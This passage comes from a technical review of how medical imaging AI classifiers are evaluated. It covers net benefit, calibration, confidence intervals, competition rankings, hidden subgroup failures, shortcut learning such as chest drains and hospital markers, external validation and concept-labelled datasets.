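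Net benefit also depends on prevalence, so a test set whose prevalence differs from the clinic's can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. At t = 20%, A has the higher net benefit in a clinic with 10% prevalence, but B would have the higher net benefit, 0.431 to 0.319, in a test set where half the patients are diseased. To correct for this, researchers can replace TP/n with sensitivity × prevalence and FP/n with (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence), using the clinic's prevalence. Cabitza and colleagues recommend doing this for several plausible prevalences and say that researchers rarely do.

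### The STRATOS review of 32 measures

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of the guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, gives the fullest comparison of these measures. It comes from STRATOS, an initiative that writes statistical guidance for observational research, and applies two criteria to 32 measures. The first is that a measure should be proper, meaning that wrong probabilities cannot be expected to score better than the right ones. The second is that it should either describe statistical performance alone or weigh the harms of errors correctly. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one and the F1 score meets neither.

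| Domain | What it measures | Recommended | Advised against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | whether diseased patients get higher probabilities | AUC | area under the precision-recall curve, partial AUC |
| Calibration | whether probabilities match the frequency of disease | calibration plot | none |
| Overall performance | how close probabilities are to the actual outcomes | plot of the probabilities for diseased and healthy patients | discrimination slope, mean absolute prediction error |
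| Classification | whether calls at one threshold are correct | none | accuracy, balanced accuracy, Youden index, diagnostic odds ratio, kappa, F1, Matthews correlation coefficient |
| Clinical utility | whether the calls would lead to better decisions | net benefit with a decision curve, or expected cost | none |

The review accepts sensitivity and specificity as descriptive measures if researchers report both. "Clinical utility" has a narrower meaning here than in laboratory medicine. Net benefit is calculated from test data and assumes that every positive call leads to action, so it does not measure any effect on patients.

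ADNEX shows why the reviewers reject accuracy. After recalibration, the number of cancers it predicted matched the number found, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69%. The corrected probabilities were higher, so more women were above the threshold. This raised sensitivity from 95% to 98% and lowered specificity from 64% to 42%. Someone choosing between the two versions by accuracy would have kept the one with the wrong probabilities. Net benefit rose only slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444.

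F1 combines precision and sensitivity, as 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), and leaves out true negatives. On the invented test set of 1,000 patients, where sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, F1 is 0.64. If "healthy" becomes the positive class, the same predictions give an F1 of 0.94.

The STRATOS advice conflicts with *Metrics Reloaded*, in which Maier-Hein and colleagues accept accuracy, balanced accuracy or a correlation coefficient for some tasks. This is partly because STRATOS considers models that estimate the probability of one outcome to support a decision, whereas *Metrics Reloaded* also covers classifiers with many classes and tasks where nobody has said which errors are worse. For a classifier that decides who gets a biopsy, the argument for the STRATOS advice is stronger, because someone must weigh false positives against false negatives anyway, and accuracy weighs them equally by default.

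Published papers rarely follow either recommendation. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Of the classification papers, 72% reported accuracy and 55% reported AUC, but only 3% reported expected calibration error, a common summary of the calibration plot.

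### How much a test set can prove

Suppose a classifier finds 45 of 50 diseased cases. Its sensitivity on these cases is 90%, but another 50 patients would probably give a different figure. Wilson's formula for a 95% confidence interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.9, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 79% to 96%. The classifier may therefore miss anywhere from about one in 25 diseased patients to one in five. The "95%" means that if researchers drew many test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. Finding 450 of 500 cases would narrow the interval to 87–92%.

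Only diseased patients count towards n in this calculation, so a test set of 1,000 patients at 5% prevalence has an n of just 50. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller group.

Other measures need a different method, and the bootstrap works for almost all of them. A computer draws cases at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the measure. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value. They fitted smooth distributions to the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks, treated these distributions as the truth and repeatedly drew small test sets from them. With ten cases, Wilson intervals for accuracy contained the true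 value close to 95% of the time, compared with 91% for intervals from this bootstrap. The difference mattered little with 25 or more cases.

Narrow intervals took far more data. A typical classification task needed about 250 cases for an interval 10 percentage points wide. For AUC, even 1,000 cases did not bring the width down to 0.05. Unequal class sizes also made intervals unreliable. With test sets of 50 cases, the bootstrap interval for accuracy failed badly only when the data were imbalanced.

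A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling patients from one population. One RARE25 model had AUCs between 0.934 and 0.960 on every held-back part of its training data, which suggested a precise result, but its AUC fell to 0.77 on the development set. Intervals can also be too narrow if researchers treat several similar images of one patient as independent cases. The RARE25 organisers resampled images rather than patients, so their intervals may be too narrow.

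Statisticians disagree about whether net benefit should have a confidence interval. Van Calster and colleagues recommend intervals for other measures but say that using them for net benefit contradicts decision analysis. They argue that a doctor has to choose a policy now, and the best choice is the one with the highest expected benefit, however uncertain. That argument holds when the choice cannot wait, but a hospital that could run a larger test before buying a classifier still has reason to ask how uncertain the estimate is.

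### Claims of outperformance

Small test sets cause more trouble when researchers compare two methods, because the differences are small too. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) examined all 221 MICCAI 2023 papers on segmentation, the task of outlining organs or lesions. More than half gave no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals. They reconstructed intervals for 77 papers by estimating the missing standard deviations from the average scores. In 65% of these papers, the second-best method's average score fell within the best method's confidence interval.

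Overlapping confidence intervals do not settle which method is better, because both methods are usually tested on the same images. If they get mostly the same images right and wrong, a small difference between them can be real. In their 2025 study, Christodoulou and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that the second-placed method was really at least as good as the first. For classifiers, this probability depends on the images that only one of the two methods gets right.

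For example, one classifier might be 90% accurate on 500 images and another 89%. Both are right on 410 images, only the first is right on 40, and only the second on 35. Their formula then gives a probability of about 28% that the second is at least as good. With 4,000 images and the same proportions, the probability falls to about 5%. Real papers are more like the smaller case, since the median test set for classification had 500 images and the median gain in accuracy was one percentage point.

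Over 80% of the 347 papers in the study claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers tested for statistical significance. Among the 43 classification papers with enough information, 86% had more than a 5% probability of a false claim, and 58% had more than 30%. The researchers did not have the original outputs, so they estimated from other datasets how often two classifiers are right on the same images. Varying that estimate did not change the conclusion. The published evidence is too weak to support the claims in that 86% of papers, though the claims may still be true.

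### Rankings that change with the metric

Competitions give every team the same hidden test set, which makes comparisons fairer, but the choice of metric can still decide who wins. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Is the winner really the best?*, reanalysed the segmentation competitions of 2015. Many used the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between the program's outline and the reference outline. Replacing it with a version that ignores the largest 5% of gaps moved one program from tenth place to first. In one task, two thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if the organisers had left out a single test case, though not the same case for every team. Competitions of that period had a median of only 20 test cases, so rankings based on larger test sets should be more stable.

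Even with a large test set, the ranking of classifiers can depend on the metric. RARE25 had over 26,000 test images, but the team that came first most often in 1,000 resamplings under AUC was not the team that did so under the area under the precision-recall curve. *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (2025) reports that, in a competition on judging the quality of heart MRI scans, resampling changed the ranking by accuracy much more than the ranking by weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises larger disagreements more. The organisers took this as support for kappa, but a metric can produce a stable ranking and still measure the wrong thing, and STRATOS advises against kappa.

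### The same scores from different features

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by including enough patients from the intended clinics, drawing the calibration plot, computing net benefit at thresholds that doctors accept, and reporting confidence intervals where they apply. Fountoukidou and Sznitman's complaint then no longer holds for prevalence, harms or chance.

But all these measures are calculated from the same table, which lists each patient's classifier score and reference answer. Net benefit also uses the threshold t and perhaps a corrected prevalence. The image affects the results only through the score. Suppose one classifier scores retinal photographs by their hard exudates and another by some difference between the cameras at two clinics. If they give every photograph in the test set the same score, they have the same AUC, calibration plot, decision curve and confidence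 intervals. Adding more patients of the same kind would make the estimates more precise but would not distinguish the classifiers. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the images, choose patients for whom the two features would lead to different scores, or examine what the network computes before it produces the score.

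## How a good score hides failing subgroups and shortcuts

The measures covered so far average over every patient in the test set, so a classifier can score well and still perform poorly on one kind of patient. It can also score well by responding to something that merely accompanies the disease, such as the scanner used for sicker patients. Researchers have found both faults in classifiers with AUCs above 0.9, including a melanoma classifier approved for the European market.

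### What averaging hides

Suppose a disease has an obvious form and a subtle form, and a test set contains 80 obvious cases, 20 subtle cases and 1,000 healthy patients. The classifier has an AUC of 0.95 for telling the obvious cases from the healthy patients, but only 0.75 for telling the subtle cases from the same healthy patients. Pairing each obvious case with each healthy patient gives 80,000 pairs, and the classifier scores the diseased patient higher in 76,000 of them. The subtle cases give 20,000 pairs, and it scores the diseased patient higher in 15,000. The AUC for the whole test set is therefore 91,000 out of 100,000, or 0.91.

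In general, when subgroups share the same healthy cases,

overall AUC = w₁AUC₁ + w₂AUC₂ + …,

where each weight w is the subgroup's share of the diseased cases. Sensitivity averages in the same way. A rare subgroup therefore has almost no effect on the total. If the subtle form made up 5% of cases and the classifier ranked them no better than chance, the overall AUC would still be 0.93.

A good overall score can also hide failure on one diagnosis when a test pools several. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports on models that answer written questions about chest X-rays. Two of them answered "no" for all 432 images that showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Those images made up only 7% of the 6,048 questions, so missing all of them lowered overall accuracy by at most seven percentage points.

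### Hidden subgroups

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) looked for subgroups like these inside the labels of existing datasets. Their most worrying example was pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung that can be fatal without treatment. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray.

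The team tested a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the test images by whether they showed one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. (Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. With those weights the two subgroups average 0.91, so the three figures can't all rest on the same healthy films.)

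Patients with a drain already have a diagnosis and treatment. An emergency department would want the software for patients without a drain, but the network was much worse at finding them.

A classifier can fail on a subgroup even when its overall score is nearly perfect. A hip fracture classifier from Adelaide had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98% of fractures, but only 90% of the subtle ones and 91% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant, but there were only 38 subtle fractures, so the 95% interval for sensitivity in that group is wide, from about 76% to 96%.

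Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find subgroups. Experts can list subtypes in advance and label them in the test set, but this catches only the subtypes they think of. A radiologist can look for patterns in the errors, which is how the drains were found, but may overlook a rare pattern. A program can also cluster the images by the features the network computes, so that people can inspect the clusters with the most errors. Clustering worked well for pneumothorax, where 84% of cases in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. It failed on a set of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", where the AUC ranged from 0.76 for degenerative joint disease to 0.98 for metal implants. They add that this gap probably matters little to patients, because joint degeneration is rarely urgent or unexpected.

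Most developers start looking for failing subgroups with the attributes they already have on record, such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this can't reveal failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal. Clustering a network's internal features may miss these failures too, because training encourages the network to discard such properties. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that the clinically important groups may not match the recorded attributes. Splitting the test set further leaves fewer cases in each group, and Reddy argues in *When Accuracy is Not Enough* that a breakdown by clinical context is just noise unless each group has enough cases.

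### How a shortcut raises the test score

The chest drain is also a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not evidence of the disease. Suppose drains appear in 80% of X-rays with a pneumothorax and 10% of those without. A program that detects only drains has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, so its AUC is (1 + 0.8 − 0.1)/2 = 0.85. Training strengthens a program's reliance on any feature that helps to predict the label, and drains are easier to see than a thin line at the edge of a lung.

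Developers usually make a test set by holding back part of the same collection. Drains are then as common in the test cases as in the training cases, so a program that detects only drains can still score well at finding pneumothorax. Among new patients who have not yet had a drain, the same program would have an AUC of 0.5.

A classifier can use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34% at Mount Sinai and about 1% at the other two sources. A neural network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of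 the image helped it identify the hospital, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough on their own.

A pneumonia classifier trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals together. On Mount Sinai images alone its AUC was 0.805, and on NIH images alone it was 0.733. The combined AUC can be higher than both because it also measures how well the classifier ranks pneumonia patients from one hospital above healthy patients from the other. In roughly three quarters of the pairs in the combined test set, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH. The classifier can rank these pairs correctly just by telling the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues showed that scoring patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, would have given an AUC of 0.861.

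They then tested the explanation directly. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% every time. Only the split between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
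| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital an image came from predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the two original hospitals and, in general, the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gains at the original hospitals are too large to be due to chance. A developer without outside data would have taken those gains for progress.

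Early COVID-19 detectors were an extreme case. Many developers took all positive images from one source and all negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, training networks on 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and on negative X-rays from the NIH. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

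Janizek calls this situation "worst-case confounding" in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's computer science department, the Allen School. A network can succeed simply by learning to recognise the dataset. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review which found that none of 62 COVID-19 imaging models was fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or bias.

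### Matching patients and editing images

To find out whether a classifier uses a shortcut, researchers can choose test patients in whom the shortcut no longer predicts the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, did this with hip X-rays from New York. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.78. For each fracture in the test set, they then picked a patient without a fracture who was as similar as possible in other respects:

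| Patients matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| age and sex | 0.76 |
| all patient variables, including body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| patient variables plus hospital variables, such as scanner and order priority | 0.52 |

An AUC of 0.52 is indistinguishable from chance, so the classifier had apparently detected almost nothing of the fractures themselves. Matching only on age and sex, the more common precaution, would not have revealed this.

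However, this was not a strong classifier. Badgeley and colleagues had only 572 training images with a fracture. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs and reduced the result to ten numbers, the first of which mostly reflected the scanner model. When they applied the same kind of matching to the Adelaide classifier, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. The Adelaide team had trained on more fractures and used a separate network to zoom in on the hip at higher resolution. A classifier can therefore learn the disease from data full of shortcuts. The two faults are also separate, because the Adelaide classifier passed the matching test and still missed more of the subtle fractures.

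Another approach is to test a classifier on images of the same patient before and after a change. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a classifier on photographs of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, taken before and after researchers added ink. The classifier had been trained on more than 120,000 images and was approved for the European market.

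| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 benign moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| with ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| with ink, cropped to the mole | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms, but the AUC fell by less than 0.05. Every mole in the second set had ink, so their scores rose together and mostly stayed in the same order. The researchers suspect that ink was more common around melanomas in the training images. If that was also true of a test set, ink could even raise the AUC.

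In a similar experiment, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a negative one, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image about a millionfold. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and these had far smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive dataset, also raised the odds. These results come from single examples, so they show that such features could sway the networks but not how often this happened.

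### Whether newer models still use shortcuts

Many current systems build on foundation models, which are large networks trained on varied images and then adapted to particular tasks. In pathology, where the images show stained slices of tissue, this variety has not removed shortcuts that depend on one hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that their internal features identified the medical centre more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer. When classifiers built on these features got the cancer type wrong, it was often because images of different cancers from the same centre resembled each other.

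*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison of 20 pathology models, none of which was fully robust. Their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Correcting for differences in staining and between centres did not eliminate the loss of performance.

Information about the hospital can be present in a model's features without affecting its diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) therefore distinguishes between encoding a cue and relying on it. To show reliance, researchers have to change the cue while preserving the clinical content and see whether the prediction changes. In the comparison of 20 models, the researchers varied how strongly centres were correlated with diagnoses. Errors increased as the correlation became stronger, which is better evidence of a shortcut than a model's ability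 to identify the centre.

The chest drain is also still a problem. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which six models trained on images and text all did better on X-rays with drains. In their own test of one of the six, MedCLIP, the difference was small. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

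That result is less reassuring than it looks. Both groups in this test include patients without a pneumothorax, so a classifier can't use the drain to separate sick from healthy patients within the drain group. The comparison would hide much of the shortcut's effect. The drain labels for the patients without a pneumothorax also came from another network. Pedersen and colleagues checked five images themselves and found that three labelled "no drain" did show one.

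*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio et al., 2026) shows that developers can weaken this shortcut once someone has identified it. In the study, clinicians directed an AI coding agent that wrote and refined the training code for a pneumothorax classifier. Using the clinicians' knowledge of drains reduced the classifier's reliance on drains, measured by partial correlation, from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false positives on images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence. The final classifier found 68% of pneumothoraces in images without drains and 55% in images with them, the reverse of the pattern in 2019.

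General methods for removing bias have worked less well. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of seven visual artefacts in skin images, which concluded that current methods do not yet remove this kind of bias. It also cites a later audit by DeGrave's team, who found that skin classifiers used background skin texture and colour balance as well as the pigment patterns dermatologists use.

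Other diseases can serve as shortcuts too. A network that learns many findings from the same reports may predict one finding from signs of another that often occurs with it. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds or removes findings in real chest X-rays, and its results suggest that leading multi-disease classifiers rely on this shortcut.

Models that answer questions in words may need the image even less. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked such models 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. One model answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Four others did use the image, but they kept about half of their previously correct answers when the researchers replaced it with an image that had the opposite label.

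### Race, sex and unequal errors

A classifier can fail on patients of one race or sex, and it can also use race and sex as shortcuts, because networks can recognise them in images. Wu and colleagues cite work by Gichoya and colleagues in which networks predicted patients' self-reported race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT. As with hospitals, this shows that the images contain the information, but not that a diagnostic classifier uses it. However, if a disease is more common in one group in the training data, a network can give everyone in that group a higher score for that disease. *RoentMod* gives the example of an enlarged heart, which is more common in older people.

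Wu and colleagues also cite Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who studied underdiagnosis, where a classifier labels a sick patient healthy. In one collection of chest X-rays, the classifier underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than white women. Reporting AUC for each group may not reveal such a gap. Pedersen and colleagues found no notable difference in AUC between men and women for pneumothorax, but that does not rule out a difference in missed cases. A classifier can rank patients equally well within two groups yet give one group lower scores throughout, and a shared operating threshold will then miss more of that group's disease. Researchers therefore need to compare each group's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the clinic will use.

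The reference standard can also hide unequal errors between groups. If the labels come from doctors' reports, and doctors missed the disease more often in one group, a classifier that repeats their mistakes will have those mistakes scored as correct. Breaking down the results by group can't correct this without better labels.

### What a test at another hospital misses

The usual safeguard against shortcuts is external validation, which means testing on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Performance often falls, though by very different amounts. When Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on NIH images, its AUC fell from 0.750 at the NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 in Indiana. The AUC of their Mount Sinai classifier fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at the NIH and 0.756 in Indiana. For a classifier trained on images from both, the AUC fell from 0.931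 at those two sites to 0.815 in Indiana. Three of these five drops were statistically significant.

The classifier trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in AUC between those hospitals and Indiana, but it still had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana. Its high score at the training hospitals exaggerated its ability, yet ranking the classifiers by the size of their drop would misleadingly put it last. A hospital should therefore compare classifiers by their external results.

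A drop in score at a new hospital does not prove a shortcut either, because the patients may be different or the hospitals may define the disease differently. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* reports that one network's average F1 score fell by 0.19 when researchers switched from a public dataset to data from a hospital in Hainan, China. But the Hainan hospital had also used tests for the infecting organism to decide which children had bacterial or viral pneumonia, so different labels may explain some of the fall. To check whether labels explained the gap in their own study, DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image. The gap remained, and it also remained when they used simpler networks.

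The more serious weakness is that the same shortcut may exist at both hospitals. If a second hospital also treats most of its pneumothorax patients before taking the X-ray, the invented program that detects only drains will have an AUC of about 0.85 there too. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study that found the same advantage for images with drains in CheXpert, a collection from a different US hospital. Zech and colleagues give portable scanners as another possible example, because staff use them for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. They warn that a classifier relying on such common practices may generalise well and still have little clinical use.

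DeGrave and colleagues found signs of this in their COVID-19 networks. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones, and differences in patient positioning also carried over to the new hospitals. Some of the performance that survived external testing may therefore have come from shortcuts. They concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' total performance.

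Testing a classifier only at the hospital that will use it does not rule out shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

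Checking the data before training can catch some of these differences. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate COVID-19 images from negative ones, that property is a potential shortcut. The method found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A clean result would not rule out shortcuts that were not tested for, such as markers or drains. Collecting more images is no guarantee either, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*.

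External validation is still necessary because it exposes shortcuts specific to one hospital. To expose shortcuts that hospitals share, researchers have to report results separately for patients without the shortcut, such as those with an untreated pneumothorax, or use matching and edited images.

### When a correlated feature is evidence

A classifier can legitimately use features outside the diseased tissue. Doctors consider a patient's age when they look for a hip fracture, and Badgeley and colleagues note that doctors interpret images better when they know the clinical context. Adding patient variables to their classifier raised its AUC from 0.78 to 0.86. They argue that a classifier working entirely on its own can benefit from such information, whether or not anyone knows it is using it. In the Allen School article, DeGrave similarly says that inferring from an image that a patient is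 old, and therefore more likely to have COVID-19, is "not wrong per se". But he adds that this shortcut is unexpected and not transparent, which could lead to an inappropriate diagnosis.

The case against such features is stronger when a doctor will combine the score with other information. Suppose the odds of a fracture are 1 to 20, old age doubles them, and a faint line in the bone multiplies them by five. For an old patient with the line, the odds are 10 to 20, or a probability of 33%. If the classifier has inferred the patient's age from the image, its output includes both factors. A doctor who believes the output reflects only the bone will double the odds again for age and arrive at 50%.

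Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 when a single model used the image and patient data together. The loss is small, but counting age twice, once through the image score and once through the patient data, also distorts the probabilities.

Relying on hospital variables is harder to defend. In the same study, variables such as the scanner and the priority of the order predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image did. The classifier could also predict from the image whether the order had been marked as a priority, with an AUC of 0.79. Doctors mark an order as urgent because they suspect something is wrong, so a classifier that relies on the order's priority presents the doctor's suspicion as new evidence. It may also stop working when the hospital buys a new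 scanner or changes its procedures.

Removing every correlated feature can also do harm. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a model to ignore a feature may remove a shortcut, suppress legitimate information, or both. For example, if a disease looks different in older patients, a network that can't use age may interpret its signs less accurately.

Whether a feature is acceptable depends on the intended use. A pneumothorax classifier that detects chest drains might help a researcher find old cases in an archive, but it is useless for finding new ones. Age could be acceptable in an autonomous screening program if the program's predictions stay accurate within each age group, but not in a score presented to radiologists as a reading of the bone alone. To judge this, clinicians need to know which features a classifier uses. Some features are plainly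 unsuitable as evidence, such as the calcified arteries that Wu and colleagues found to be the leading observation for predicting major depression from CT scans.

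## Choosing the clinical concepts and labelling them

The radiologist who noticed that a classifier was missing pneumothoraces without chest drains could confirm the pattern only by labelling every test image for drains. Every test of clinical concepts likewise needs a list of concepts and trustworthy labels for which of them are present in each image. If the list leaves out an important finding or the labels are wrong, the test may fail a good classifier or pass a bad one.

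### Where the lists come from

Most lists come from rules that clinicians already use. One of the simplest is for diabetic macular edema, a build-up of fluid in the macula, the central part of the retina, which blurs vision. A photograph doesn't show the fluid directly, so graders estimate the risk from hard exudates. Fountoukidou and Sznitman (2023), in *A reinforcement learning approach for VQA validation*, use this rule:

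| Grade | Finding |
|---|---|
| 0 | no visible hard exudates |
| 1 | hard exudates, all of them more than one optic disc diameter from the fovea |
| 2 | at least one hard exudate within one optic disc diameter of the fovea |

The fovea is the centre of the macula, and the optic disc is the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Measuring in disc diameters makes the rule independent of magnification. If the disc is 500 pixels wide and the nearest exudate is 620 pixels from the fovea, the eye is grade 1. Another small exudate at 480 pixels would make it grade 2. A grader therefore has to recognise exudates, find the fovea, outline the disc and compare distances, but a classifier that outputs only the grade may do none of this.

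Turning a rule into yes/no labels can lose part of it. Fountoukidou and Sznitman recorded whether exudates, the fovea and the optic disc were present in each quarter of the image, but not the distances between them. They assumed that exudates in the same quarter as the fovea were within one disc diameter of it, which was true for 96% of their 210 images. The assumption failed for about eight images, but the whole collection had just 13 images of grade 1, so it could be wrong for much of that grade.

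Dermatologists have a longer list for moles, the 7-point checklist, which they apply to dermoscopic images (magnified photographs taken with a special light). According to *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021), the checklist dates from 1998, and its developers chose the criteria for their association with melanoma in 342 lesions, 117 of them melanomas. Three major criteria count two points each:

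- an atypical pigment network
- a blue-whitish veil, which is a structureless blue area under a whitish haze
- an atypical pattern of blood vessels

Four minor criteria are worth one point each: irregular streaks, irregular blotches, irregular dots or globules, and signs that part of the lesion has regressed. A mole with an atypical network and irregular dots therefore scores 3 out of 10. Recognising the concepts does not guarantee the right diagnosis. *Bulk Production Augmentation Towards Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis* (2021) cites a sensitivity of 75.0% and a specificity of 76.2% for 40 experts using the checklist.

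Several of these criteria are matters of degree. A pigment network, for example, is a grid of pigmented lines. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) explains that a typical network, with lines of even colour, thickness and spacing, normally indicates a benign mole, whereas an uneven, atypical one can suggest melanoma. Labelling both only as "pigment network" would group a reassuring sign with a possible sign of melanoma.

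For breast images, radiologists use BI-RADS (the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), a standard vocabulary for describing findings and grading suspicion. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues derived 15 concepts from it for ultrasound and used 31 for mammography. A round or oval mass with sharply defined margins is probably benign, while an irregular shape or spiculated (spiky) margins suggest cancer. In the guideline text they wrote for their system, the most suspicious feature determines the category, so one spiculated margin can outweigh several benign signs, whereas the 7-point checklist adds the signs up.

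The same guideline treats a mass that is taller than it is wide as suspicious, because this suggests it is growing across tissue layers. But the list of 15 ultrasound concepts doesn't include orientation, so a test based on that list could not show whether a classifier uses it.

### Image collections with concept labels

Few collections have concept labels, because an expert has to examine every image. *Indian Diabetic Retinopathy Image Dataset (IDRiD)* (Porwal, Pachade and colleagues, 2018) describes a retinal collection from one eye clinic in India. Derm7pt applies the 7-point checklist to skin lesions, and its *7-point criteria evaluation Database* page lists over 2,000 images. SkinCon covers skin disease more generally, with 48 concepts such as plaque, scale and various colours. *DermaCon-IN* is a newer collection from clinics in South India with a very similar list of concepts.

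| Collection | Size | Concept labels | Who labelled the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDRiD | 516 images | outlines of four kinds of lesion, on 81 images only | a master's student, with review by two retinal specialists |
| Derm7pt | 1,011 cases, over 2,000 images | seven checklist criteria | experts |
| SkinCon | 3,886 images | 48 concepts | clinicians |
| DermaCon-IN | 5,450 images of 2,993 patients | similar to SkinCon, with some additions | board-certified dermatologists |
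| BUS-BRA (breast ultrasound) | 1,875 images of 1,064 patients | 15 BI-RADS concepts | one radiologist |

Only some of the images in a dataset may have the labels a researcher needs. Medical experts graded all 516 IDRiD images for retinopathy and macular edema, but only 81 images have outlines showing where the exudates are.

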